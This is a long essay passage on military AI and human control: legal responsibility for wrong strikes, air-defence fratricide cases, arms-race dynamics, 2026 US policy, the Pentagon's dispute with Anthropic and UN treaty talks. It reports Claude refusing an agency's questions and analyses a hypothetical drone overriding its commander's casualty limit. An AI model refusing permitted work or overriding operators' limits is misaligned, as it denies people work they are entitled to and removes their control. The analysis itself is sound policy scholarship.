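Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a military commander meets the second condition if she "knew" or "should have known". A commander who ignored warnings therefore cannot use ignorance as an excuse. If inspections after earlier strikes had shown her that reviewers often approved the wrong house, she could hardly claim that the next error surprised her.

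But the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and a machine cannot commit one because it has no criminal intent. An officer who honestly mistakes a family home for an enemy position usually does not commit a war crime either, since international criminal law generally requires intent or, on some readings, recklessness. Without an underlying crime, her commander cannot be guilty of failing to prevent one. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses a survey by the lawyer Neha Jain of doctrines that might fill this gap. But stretching criminal law to cover honest mistakes would also make it easier to convict the person in the crumple zone.

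This part of the gap is older than AI. In October 2015, an American gunship crew mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for another building and attacked it, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but charged none with a crime, because it judged the errors unintentional.

A state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces even if no individual is found guilty, and it may have to pay compensation if they break the law of war. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the United States paid China $28 million for the building and made a voluntary payment of $4.5 million for the dead and injured. Two governments can arrange such payments more easily than a single family can obtain one, since a family can seldom sue a foreign army. A state may have broken no law if its forces took every feasible precaution and made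 a reasonable mistake.

### Who answers for the wrong house

Whether the officer is to blame depends on what she could have found out. If a recent photograph on her second screen showed children's bicycles in the yard and she did not look, that was ordinary negligence. If she had only the ally's summary and the score, she had little to check either against. She could still have refused, as The Cove reminds its readers, but refusal is a real option only if the army does not treat it as a failure to do her job. An officer who used her ninety seconds well and was still wrong should explain what she did, but she does not deserve punishment.

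The commander had more control over the danger, even though she never saw the house. A house does not move, so unless someone was about to fire from it, she could have allowed ten minutes and a second source of evidence. If she set ninety seconds to get more strikes per night, she also chose the additional errors. If the ally's engineers knew that their software confused neighbouring buildings and did not say so, some of the blame is theirs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition is meant to rule out this division of knowledge.

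"Humans remain responsible" often accurately describes the people who fielded the system and set the terms of its use, because they controlled the risk and could have measured it. When applied to the officer, it means she has a duty to judge, which is fair only if the army gives her the evidence, time and authority to do so. The phrase hides a gap in responsibility when an inquiry applies it to her and stops there, or when nobody has decided in advance which errors are tolerable and who will answer for them. There may still be some deaths for which nobody deserves blame, as in wars without AI. The state can still owe the relatives an explanation and compensation, regardless of how much control anyone had at 02:47.

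## What happens to human control when states compete?

The commander who allowed ninety seconds for each decision probably had an enemy in mind. If the other side can find and hit her guns within two minutes, ten minutes seems too long to review each target. Some scholars of international security therefore judge human control less by a ministry's principles than by what its forces buy, practise and do. They find that human control has been shrinking for decades.

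### How practice sets standards

In political science, a norm is a shared standard of appropriate behaviour. States sometimes create norms by debating in public and agreeing on a rule, as they did in banning blinding laser weapons. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, argue that norms also grow out of practice. Engineers design a weapon, an army tests it, and instructors train crews to use it, and at each stage someone decides how much a person will do. After a few years the arrangement seems normal, and the designers of the next weapon start from it, although no parliament or conference has discussed it.

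Bode and Huelss distinguish fundamental norms, which concern what is morally right, from procedural norms, which concern what works. They worry that procedural norms can gradually change what people think morality requires. For example, an army might promise "adequate human judgement" but train its missile crews to approve a launch within eight seconds. Over time, it could come to accept whatever judgement a person can exercise in eight seconds as adequate.

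Bode and Huelss (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, treat armed drones as a precedent. No treaty prohibits drones, and having them seems to have made targeted killing acceptable to some states. They also note that, among older weapons, states regulated submarines, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons only after using them in war, but banned blinding lasers before they were fully operational. Public debate can therefore come first, but it did so in only one of these four cases.

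It is hard to tell a norm from a habit because people can regularly break a rule they still accept, as motorists may when they speed. Evidence that a smaller human role has become a standard, and not just a common failing, would include armies training for it, defending it and keeping it after it has gone wrong.

### Air defence crews

Air defence is a good place to look for such signs, because armies automated it long before the debate over military AI. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied four that had shot down the wrong aircraft.

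| Incident | System | Deaths | The crew's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, July 1988 | Aegis, on the USS Vincennes | 290 | Disregarded correct information on their displays |
| British and American jets, March and April 2003 | Patriot | 3 | Had about a minute before the first launch, and training that told them to trust the system |
| Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, July 2014 | Buk | 298 | Saw a symbol on a screen; may have used an automatic or semi-automatic mode |
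| Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, January 2020 | Tor-M1 | 176 | Had about ten seconds, and could not get a request through to their superiors |

The Patriot case is the most detailed. Patriot's radar tracks airborne objects, and its software classifies them as aircraft or one of several kinds of missile, using features such as flight profile and point of origin. In semi-automatic mode, the crew make the firing decisions. In automatic mode, once the crew have set the battery to "ready", it can fire unless they stop it within a few seconds.

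In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars like Patriot's own. Several things had to go wrong:

1. The software's description of an anti-radiation missile covered the many types found worldwide, not just those that Iraq was known to have.
2. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and the Tornado did not reply.
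3. The crew had no other good source of information, and their training had taught them to engage early.
4. They launched. The person who made the call was a second lieutenant, aged 22 and fresh out of training.

A Patriot battery then locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery first. On 2 April two Patriots shot down an American F-18. Two of the 11 Patriot engagements in the campaign hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18%, which the US Army called unacceptable. The Iraqi air force had stayed on the ground, so almost every aircraft over the battlefield was friendly and, as with the list of 590 names, even a rare misclassification was bound to affect mostly the wrong people.

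The Army already knew that Patriot's software misclassified objects and that the identification query often failed, but it kept expecting a technical fix and did not explain the weaknesses to its crews. It had also reduced their training in the twelve years since the first Gulf War because it trusted the automatic mode. Much of that trust came from official claims that Patriot had destroyed 79% of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel. A later congressional report put the overall figure below 9%.

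According to Bode and Watts, American law has since 1987 allowed missile defences such as Patriot to fire only by "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority", but nobody defined the phrase. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for many years, wrote that a crew could satisfy this requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the console.

Bode and Watts conclude that in some situations human control of air defences has become effectively meaningless. In their view, a controller needs to understand how the system picks targets and where it fails, know what is happening around her, and be able to question its choices. The people who attacked the Tornado formally decided to fire, but they met hardly any of these conditions. Nobody planned this, because each software update moved only a little more of the work to the machine.

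Bode and Watts chose four failures, so their study cannot show how often crews do well, and only Patriot is a clear case of misplaced trust in a machine. The Vincennes crew trusted their system too little. Iran said its crew had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. The software would hardly have confused the two, which suggests that the crew was operating the system manually. Bode and Watts reply that haste and complexity explain both kinds of mistake. That is plausible, but it means that giving crews more control would not always have helped.

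The record gives mixed support to the theory about norms. The Army trained for a reduced human role, and the review after the shootdowns did not change training much. But Patriot crews then had to get specific authorisation from the Air Force before engaging, so practice can move back towards human control after a bad enough failure.

### Vague words and commercial suppliers

The 1987 law helps explain Lucy Suchman's objection that vague principles make military AI look proper without limiting it. The phrase "affirmative human decision" sounds like a safeguard, but because nobody defined it, its meaning came from the crews' routine, and the Army could truthfully say it obeyed the law. Routine could also come to define "appropriate levels of human judgment." An official asked whether a new weapon is acceptable can cite that phrase, and the people asking may accept it as an answer.

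Armed forces mostly interpret "appropriate" for themselves. Lawyers also work with vague words such as "reasonable", but judges usually decide what those words mean, in public and after hearing both sides.

Critics, including Schwarz, add that commercial suppliers have their own priorities. A software company grows by selling to more users, and its investors want it to grow quickly. Speed is more impressive in a demonstration than careful review. Software firms are also used to releasing products early and correcting them later, which is tolerable in a calendar app but not in a targeting system. Before the Minab strike, some users apparently expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence. The case shows how soldiers' expectations of a product can differ from what the company sells, but it does not show that commercial pressure caused the difference.

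### When a rival removes the reviewer

Competition could reduce human control even if every word were precise and every supplier careful. Bode and Huelss expect more pressure to take people out of targeting as the speed of machines becomes an advantage over slower human responses. A small model shows how this might work. Two rival states each decide whether to keep a human reviewer for every attack. The numbers rank the outcomes for one of them, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), on the assumption that speed usually wins:

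| | Rival keeps its reviewers | Rival removes them |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps its reviewers | 3 | 1 |
| State removes them | 4 | 2 |

Removing the reviewers is better for the state whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival keeps its reviewers, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival removes them. The rival reasons the same way, so both remove their reviewers and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get by keeping them. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and moral principles do not change the result unless a state cares enough about them to rank the outcomes differently.

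Now suppose that weapons without reviewers make expensive mistakes, such as shooting down the state's own pilots. It might then prefer that both sides keep their reviewers (4) to being the only one without them (3). Let p be the probability, in the state's opinion, that its rival will keep its reviewers. Treating the ranks as amounts, the state does better to keep its own if

4p + 1(1 − p) > 3p + 2(1 − p)

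1 + 3p > 2 + p

p > 1/2

A state may want to keep its human reviewers but remove them anyway if it thinks its rival is too likely to remove its own. Trust between rivals is hard to build because an inspector can count missiles but can't easily check whether a person approves each launch, which may depend on a line of code. Bode and Huelss think that many existing weapons could be made more autonomous with just a software update.

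Speed matters more in some fights than in others. If two armed vehicles meet on a road and one fires after three seconds while the other waits ten for approval, the slower crew may die. But when an enemy stops reviewing its own strikes, a commander still has as much time to examine a bridge before attacking it, although she may feel that she must now hit more bridges per day. Competition is therefore a strong argument for reducing human review in missile defence and close combat, but a much weaker one for strikes on buildings, including the school in Minab.

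### American policy in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, the official procedures American forces use to decide what to fire at. It did not publish the text, though earlier editions had appeared online. Bloomberg reviewed the document and reported in June that it describes a future change from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to a new chapter on the future, the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

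That is the competitive argument in an official text, though "may require" is a forecast rather than an order. More cautious passages tell the armed forces not to rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and make commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tool they use. The doctrine also says that "unambiguous ethical guidelines" are needed but does not contain them.

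The cautious passages are hard to reconcile with the forecast, because people who monitor a machine that acts on its own lose concentration and stop questioning what they see, as the Army found with Patriot.

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is consistent with the doctrine, which describes a possible future rather than current practice. The statement goes further than Directive 3000.09, which does not require a human in the loop, so the department could drop the practice without breaking its own rule. The statement can be true only if the department does not count Patriot and Phalanx as AI, since both can select and fire at targets in automatic mode.

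For a report of 14 October, the Government Accountability Office surveyed ten officials about ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets. According to KJZZ, four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage.

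Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to establish a rate. Even if the sample were random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share of about 12% to 74%. The staffing figures are firmer. In 2023, the division that helps to teach the tenets received permission to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had filled three of the posts and was unlikely to fill the rest. In a January 2026 speech, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called military AI a race in which moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

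On 30 September Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which a four-star general or admiral will lead. He complained that the Pentagon's procedures were not keeping up with changes in warfare, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command's approved mission, which Vincent quotes from a memo of 30 November, is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems quickly and to win "the cost exchange", in which a cheap drone destroys something expensive. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but the memo's signatories write that Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not legislate. The mission does not mention human judgement, but mission statements rarely list such conditions. Many military drones have a pilot on the ground, so buying more drones would not necessarily leave fewer decisions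 to people.

This evidence shows that American leaders value speed and see their rivals as a reason for it, but not that American forces have already removed people from decisions because a rival did so first.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic tried to set limits by contract on how the Pentagon could use its models. The models were already in use on the Pentagon's classified networks when talks over their further use broke down early in 2026. The department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic would not allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bloomberg, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the technology was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. A more reliable model could remove only the first objection.

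In March the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let it exclude the company's products from defence contracts. In August a federal court in California struck down one designation as retaliation for the company's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

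Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read the law as not requiring bad intent, and the appeals judges did not find that Anthropic meant any harm. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would breach its terms. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during a battle. Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out, but the judges gave weight to the company's role in training the model and its ability, in theory, to supply updates.

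Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed similar pro-government rulings three times since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). As of 4 December, the court does not appear to have published a decision on the request.

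Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC in November that his department does not use Claude for "war activities". He also said that Anthropic forbids its use for battlefield management and weapons development, a much wider ban than the two limits reported from the talks.

The department has a serious argument, because officers cannot plan around a tool that may refuse an order, and many people would rather have an elected government than a company decide which lawful operations go ahead. But officers can plan around a limit written into a contract, and a buyer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. Designating the company a risk goes further than changing suppliers, because contractors may also have to remove its products from their defence work.

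The dispute weakens the simple version of the argument about commercial priorities, because the supplier wanted tighter limits than the customer. It also suggests that companies face a dilemma like the one states face. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the ruling may let the government use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A company that insists on a human decision can now lose its own contract and its sales to other defence firms, while a competitor that does not insist can take both.

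### Other armed forces

Britain is also trying to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it. The campaign group Drone Wars UK, which co-published the air defence study, describes a planned Digital Targeting Web that would use AI for targeting and strikes in *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*. General Sir Richard Barrons, who helped write the government's defence review, told a parliamentary committee that he preferred the name "digital kill web". In an exercise in Estonia, according to Drone Wars UK's *Drone footage shows ‘manifestly unlawful’ US strike on civilians*, the army passed targets to a system called PRIISM for legal review, estimates of harm to civilians and the choice of weapon. It is unclear from this description whether PRIISM only helps lawyers do the legal review or does part of it for them, which would mean handing a moral judgement to software.

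Israel exports weapons with autonomous functions as well as using them. The manufacturer of the Harop, a loitering munition, describes it as able to search for, identify and attack targets by itself. India and Azerbaijan have also operated it, and Bode and Huelss cite media reports that Azerbaijan hit a bus with one in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2016. Those reports do not establish whether a person chose the bus as a target. If states' practice does create norms, exports like the Harop would spread them, because the buyer gets the weapon's operating modes and usually the seller's training.

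In Ukraine, the pressure to reduce human control comes from jamming as well as speed. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, cites reports that Ukrainian loitering munitions strike without human approval in the last stage of an attack. A drone that needs its pilot until the end cannot reach its target if the enemy jams the radio link 500 metres away. How much the lack of final approval matters morally depends on what the pilot decided earlier. If she had already chosen a particular tank, the software only carries out her decision, but if it can switch to another vehicle after the link fails, it may select a target she never chose.

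The evidence on Russia and China is thinner and older. Bode and Huelss mention press reports from 2017 and 2018 that the Russian arms maker Kalashnikov had built machine learning into weapons. China told other governments in 2016 that it favoured a binding agreement on the use of autonomous weapons, but it did not define them, and by 2021 it supported a ban only on using them, not on developing them. A state with that position could publicly support the ban and still be ready to deploy such weapons as soon as a rival did. Its rivals could suspect this, and that suspicion is enough for the second version of the model to apply.

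States that move in the same direction are not necessarily copying each other. Bode notes that armed forces also want AI because they cannot analyse all their data by hand and, in countries such as Britain and Japan, struggle to recruit. A country without enemies might automate for those reasons too.

### The case for keeping up

Human control can endanger the people a weapon is meant to protect, as happened with Patriot. A new rule required crews to ask the Air Force for permission to fire. This protected friendly pilots, but a ballistic missile arrives too soon for anyone to ask. According to Hawley, whom Bode and Watts quote, the rule "took Patriot out of the fight". If such a missile had hit a barracks while the crew waited for an answer, the soldiers inside would have died because of human control. A government that keeps slow procedures while its enemy does not is deciding partly on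 behalf of its own troops and the towns they defend. Their safety is a moral reason for speed that the critics sometimes overlook.

Commanders also have good reasons, apart from any ethics framework, to want weapons that behave predictably. An unpredictable air defence system, for example, might hit their own side's aircraft. Bode and Watts acknowledge that militaries want more control, and write that clear standards could help states that operate air defences.

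However, that self-interest guards against friendly fire fairly well but protects foreign civilians poorly. When a Tornado is lost, colleagues know the crew, officials hold an inquiry and an ally wants an explanation. When software marks the wrong house in enemy territory, the army may never learn of the mistake.

Some writers think the ethical alarm is misplaced. The philosopher Michael Robillard, who denies that autonomous weapons make genuine decisions, would direct moral questions to the people who design and use them. On that view, the trouble with Patriot in 2003 was ordinary bad management. The criteria were broad, the software had known faults, and the crews lacked training. An army could have corrected all of these without giving up automation, and the Army had had twelve years to act on near misses with friendly aircraft in the first Gulf War.

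## Can the frameworks be repaired?

If poor management caused the Patriot shootdowns, better rules might have prevented them. Lawyers, researchers and diplomats have proposed redefining the human role in military AI, banning the weapons that people are least able to control, and turning voluntary promises into law. Achieving one of these would not guarantee the others. A binding treaty, for example, could still be too vague to restrict anything.

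### Commanding a machine instead of supervising it

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose replacing the idea of meaningful human control. They define such control as direct supervision of a system by an operator who can intervene. They find it paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then limit their autonomy to allow such supervision. A constant link to an operator also gives the enemy something to jam.

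Hepworth and colleagues model their proposal on mission command, which most Western armies say they practise. A commander tells her subordinates what to achieve and why, sets the risks they may take, and leaves them to work out how. The proposal would similarly let machines act with "disciplined initiative" within the commander's intent. In an earlier version, which Hepworth and colleagues cite, S. K. Devitt suggested that commanders write instructions in advance for a range of situations, much as patients record their wishes about future medical care.

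This is a reply to Schwarz's premise that people cannot control what they cannot follow, since a commander controls her platoon without following its every move. It resembles Wood's defence of weapons with no human in the loop, but Wood requires a user who can foresee a weapon's effects. Hepworth and colleagues say it may not always be possible to predict what a machine will do. Instead of relying on prediction, they would have engineers give the machine constraints and preferences that reflect the legal, ethical and military factors a commander has to consider.

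Their one worked example is fictional and does not involve an attack. A driverless vehicle must carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes, puts concealment ahead of speed, and orders the vehicle to send her a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7%. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour without her reply. The commander finds out partway through and approves.

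Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working well. For an evacuation it probably is, because the soldier might die if the vehicle waited. But suppose the armed drone with a limit of five civilian deaths has lost contact and predicts that attacking the mortar would kill seven civilians. If the commander's intent to silence the mortar can override her limit, the limit does little to protect the people in the apartment block. If it cannot, the drone holds fire because the limit is fixed, and its interpretation of her intent adds nothing to their safety.

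The concept depends on machines interpreting intent correctly, but Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". They accept that mutual trust, a principle of mission command, does not apply to machines, but think a commander's confidence in a tested system may be enough. That confidence would depend on testing, which is hardest for broad tasks in unfamiliar places.

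Meaningful human command makes the objection to moral delegation more pressing. Hepworth and colleagues consider machines well suited to accepting risk because they can quantify it, but a probability does not determine how much danger to a bystander is acceptable. The more freedom a machine has to trade risk against the purpose of a mission, the more of that judgement it takes over.

### Asking more of the operator

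Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, objects to the word "meaningful" for a different reason. A person can have all the means of control, including a kill switch, without any duty to use them. He proposes "mindful human control", under which the user is present, conscious and undistracted, and makes a deliberate judgement instead of working through a checklist. Users also monitor their own state of mind to notice when tiredness or prejudice may be affecting them. He compares this with a proposal by Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute to require "meaningful human deliberation", which would make human reasoning a non-negotiable part of decisions to use force.

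Both ideas address the cognitive part of Schwarz's argument, in which operators accept a machine's output without thinking. Holland Michel intends his standard for all military AI, so it would cover the officer who reviews 590 names as well as the crew of an autonomous weapon. He suggests, for example, that a weapon's software should not accept an approval until the user has checked a second source for signs of civilians near the target. This requirement fits the evidence that reviewers need something to check a recommendation against. An inspector could also see from the system's log whether the user had opened the second source.

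The rest of the standard is harder to verify. Holland Michel calls mindfulness measurable, but a log records how long an officer looked at a screen, not how well she was thinking. Attention also cannot make up for missing evidence. At Minab, an officer could have read the outdated database entry with complete concentration and still approved the strike. Holland Michel also suggests that investigators use mindfulness to assess the operator's actions after an incident. They should, but if they start there, they may again blame the operator before asking who set her time limit.

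"It is impossible to rush a mindful act," he writes. That is a good reason to slow down strikes on buildings, but a ship's crew with eight seconds to stop a missile cannot slow down. The standard must therefore either forbid automatic missile defence or apply to the person who switched the system on. In the second case, that person can meet the standard with a judgement made before the missile appeared, even though the standard is meant to keep the user's mind on the attack.

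### Judgement at every stage

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes control as a series of judgements that people make throughout a system's life. Engineers choose the training data, the learning method and what the operator will see. Commanders decide whether to deploy the system, where, for how long and against what. Operators guide, watch and stop it. The article argues that operators have the least control in some ways, although public debate often treats them as the main safeguard. They may be tired or overloaded, and their screens may hide the system's uncertainty.

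This is a more realistic account of where control lies. The choice of a threshold for Lavender and the ninety seconds allowed in the Australian example probably mattered more than anything a reviewer did afterwards. The account also partly answers Schwarz's premise that classification settles moral questions before a person sees them. The article recommends that lawyers take part from the start of design, because otherwise engineers' technical choices effectively decide whether a weapon can comply with the law. People would then settle more of the moral questions knowingly, though not all of them, since training sets the weights. The article also accepts that testing cannot predict every outcome, especially against an enemy who adapts.

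When judgement is divided among many people, each of them can exercise it without anyone judging whether their choices are safe in combination. Suppose engineers choose a loose threshold because they expect reviewers to spend ten minutes on each name. The commander allows 20 seconds because she has heard that the software is accurate, and the reviewer assumes that somebody has already checked any name with a high score.

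The article recommends that states specify who exercises judgement, when and where. That would help if the list included a named officer with a duty to approve the whole arrangement. It would also make the frameworks less vague, because anyone with access to the file could check whether that officer had approved the threshold and the review time together. A breach of a promise of "appropriate" judgement is harder to prove.

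### Banning what people cannot control

The ICRC would narrow the use of autonomous weapons as well as improve supervision. It wants states to prohibit those that are unpredictable and those that target people. For all others, it would limit the targets, duration and area of operation, and set requirements for human supervision. In a working paper for the UN talks, the ICRC (2026) recommended restricting the targets to "military objectives by nature".

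A tank or a warship is a military objective by nature, while a farmhouse becomes one only through its use or circumstances, for instance if soldiers fire from its windows. Software can learn what a tank looks like, but telling from a picture whether soldiers are using a farmhouse is much harder, and the answer may change within an hour. Restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature therefore keeps them away from many of the targets that take most interpretation. Someone must still judge proportionality, because an attack on a tank parked beside a farmhouse could harm civilians inside. If the area is small and the attack short, a commander can do more of that weighing herself before launch.

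The loitering munition over the town would break both prohibitions. The one at sea would attack an object that is military by nature, within a small area and for half an hour, but it might still fail the supervision test because nobody can call it back. The ban on targeting people would not protect the warship's crew, who would die because the weapon targeted their ship. The ICRC's line is therefore easier to defend by appealing to predictability than to dignity, since a radar signal identifies a warship far better than a camera identifies a fighter.

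Banning a weapon means accepting the critics' point that people cannot adequately control it, or should not use it even if they could. This is consistent with a framework that allows AI only under human control, which already rules out any use in which control is impossible. The ICRC's bans identify some of those uses, so a ministry cannot endorse the principle and still buy the weapons. The uses that remain permitted are fewer and easier to defend. Critics may object that the framework then gives up much of what armies want from learned systems. They may be right, but the framework would still be coherent.

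The word "unpredictable" would need a more exact definition. A draft that the ICRC (2026) reviewed in August prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. The ICRC explained that this clause reflected the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. Without agreed standards for testing, a government could therefore accept the clause and say it already complied. The ban on targeting people would be easier to apply, though a software update could add people to a weapon's list of targets after an inspection.

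Neither prohibition applies to decision-support systems, because a person formally approves each attack. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese account that draws on the conference documents, the UN experts' final report makes the boundary clearer by excluding cases in which the people who plan or carry out an attack decide on the specific target and timing. An army could argue that adding an approval button takes a weapon outside the definition, even if the reviewer has only 20 seconds. Other governments could reply that the reviewer has not really decided anything, but they would have to show how the reviewer works. The CSIS proposal to count targeting software as a weapon system would close this gap, though drafters would have to keep ordinary intelligence databases out of the definition.

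### A promise in American law

The Pentagon can revise its own directive, and the June memorandum requires it to review the text every year. An act of Congress would be harder to change. Senator Mark Kelly's provision in the Senate committee's defence bill would write human authority over lethal force into law, but it will lapse if Congress does not finish the bill by 3 January 2027.

Kelly's proposal addresses the complaint that the department enforces its own promises, but it does not show that people can keep up with learned systems or understand them. Its effect would also depend on how "authority" is defined, since a commander who can ground a drone has authority over it even if she never sees what it attacks. The 1987 law on missile defence had a similar weakness, because Patriot crews could satisfy it with almost no understanding of what they were firing at.

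A more specific law could require reviewers to see a second, recent source of evidence before a planned strike on a building. It could also require the Pentagon to report how often reviewers reject a recommendation. It would leave less room for interpretation than a general promise of human authority.

### The UN talks

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. By 2025, as Hepworth and colleagues note, the convention's expert group had moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new phrase combines "judgement", which the Pentagon prefers, with "control", which campaigners prefer, and "context-appropriate", a qualifier already found in British policy.

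The compromise did not resolve the old disagreement. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair asked whether the phrase allowed people to exercise judgement and control indirectly, before a weapon selects its target. If it does, the officer at sea could comply by choosing the area and the time limit, but otherwise her munition is unlawful wherever she sends it.

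States also disagreed about whether the phrase on human control and judgement created a new duty. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that a draft from November 2024 would have prohibited weapons that operate without such control and judgement. The chair later moved the phrase from the section on existing law to the one on duties specific to these weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. But Turkey said the final report's references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control, a United Nations transcript shows. In March the United States had rejected the term "human control".

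The experts adopted that report by consensus on 4 September 2026. 日本時事新聞 lists some fairly concrete measures from it. States should operate the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit their targets, duration and area, and be able to stop them where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and automation bias. The ICRC complained that the experts had mostly confirmed general principles and had not agreed on the content of prohibitions and limits. It said that a ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but did not make it into the final text.

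The treaty's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended in the early hours of 21 November. Governments arrived with very different plans for the next stage:

| | Kind of text | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
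| Agreed mandate | Legal force undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the conference agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument. The experts will recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. This goes further than their previous mandate, which was only to formulate elements of an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the way to a binding instrument was "still open", according to A News. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity.

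ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and Israel in particular blocked progress, mainly because they did not want the instrument to be binding. The conference's final document does not name the states that objected, but an earlier vote supports this account. On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the treaty's members to negotiate an instrument. Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

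In a paper of 4 November, summarised by 日本時事新聞, the United States gave practical reasons for preferring a non-binding text. Governments can revise such a text more easily as technology and military practice change, and can apply it without waiting for ratification. The United States also argued that autonomy, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. According to the Los Angeles Times, Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop autonomous weapons. Both explanations could be true. A government that expects its rivals to cheat has a reason to avoid binding limits, even if it would prefer everyone to have them.

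The conference decides by consensus, so one government could block a recommendation for a binding protocol in 2028. The General Assembly could start a separate process by majority vote, but a treaty binds only the states that join it. Japan argued in 2024 that rules will be effective only if the countries with the most advanced technology participate. That is a good argument for including those countries, but requiring their participation also lets the states with the most to lose from strict rules decide how strict the rules will be.

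### The view that existing law is enough

Some governments, including the United States and Russia, argue that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States wrote that this law applies to the use of any weapon system. Critics of autonomous weapons do not dispute that, and *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) also explains that existing law applies to these weapons. The disagreement is about whether autonomous weapons need rules of their own.

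Existing law already places substantial limits on military AI. An officer would break the duty of distinction if she launched a munition over a town knowing that it could not tell fighters from other armed men. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires its parties to review whether new weapons are lawful. Just Security argues that reviewers cannot do this properly without examining how engineers designed the software. A thorough review could therefore stop a badly tested classifier before any commander received it.

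This view avoids the charge of incoherence by dropping the condition that led to it. An army may then use a system that nobody can understand, provided its effects stay within the law. But this gives up the additional assurance that the ethics frameworks were supposed to provide. It also leaves the question of moral delegation unsettled. Asaro reads the law as implicitly requiring human judgement, but a government that reads it differently can let software assess proportionality without breaking any express rule.

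Existing law also requires *feasible* precautions, and an army's own procedures affect what is feasible. An officer with ten minutes and a satellite archive can look for a playground, but one with ninety seconds and only a score may have taken every feasible precaution after checking almost nothing. The people who plan attacks must take precautions too, so setting a needlessly short deadline could itself be unlawful. But no rule sets how long a review must last or what evidence the officer must see, and an army that wants faster strikes will usually be the first to judge what was feasible.
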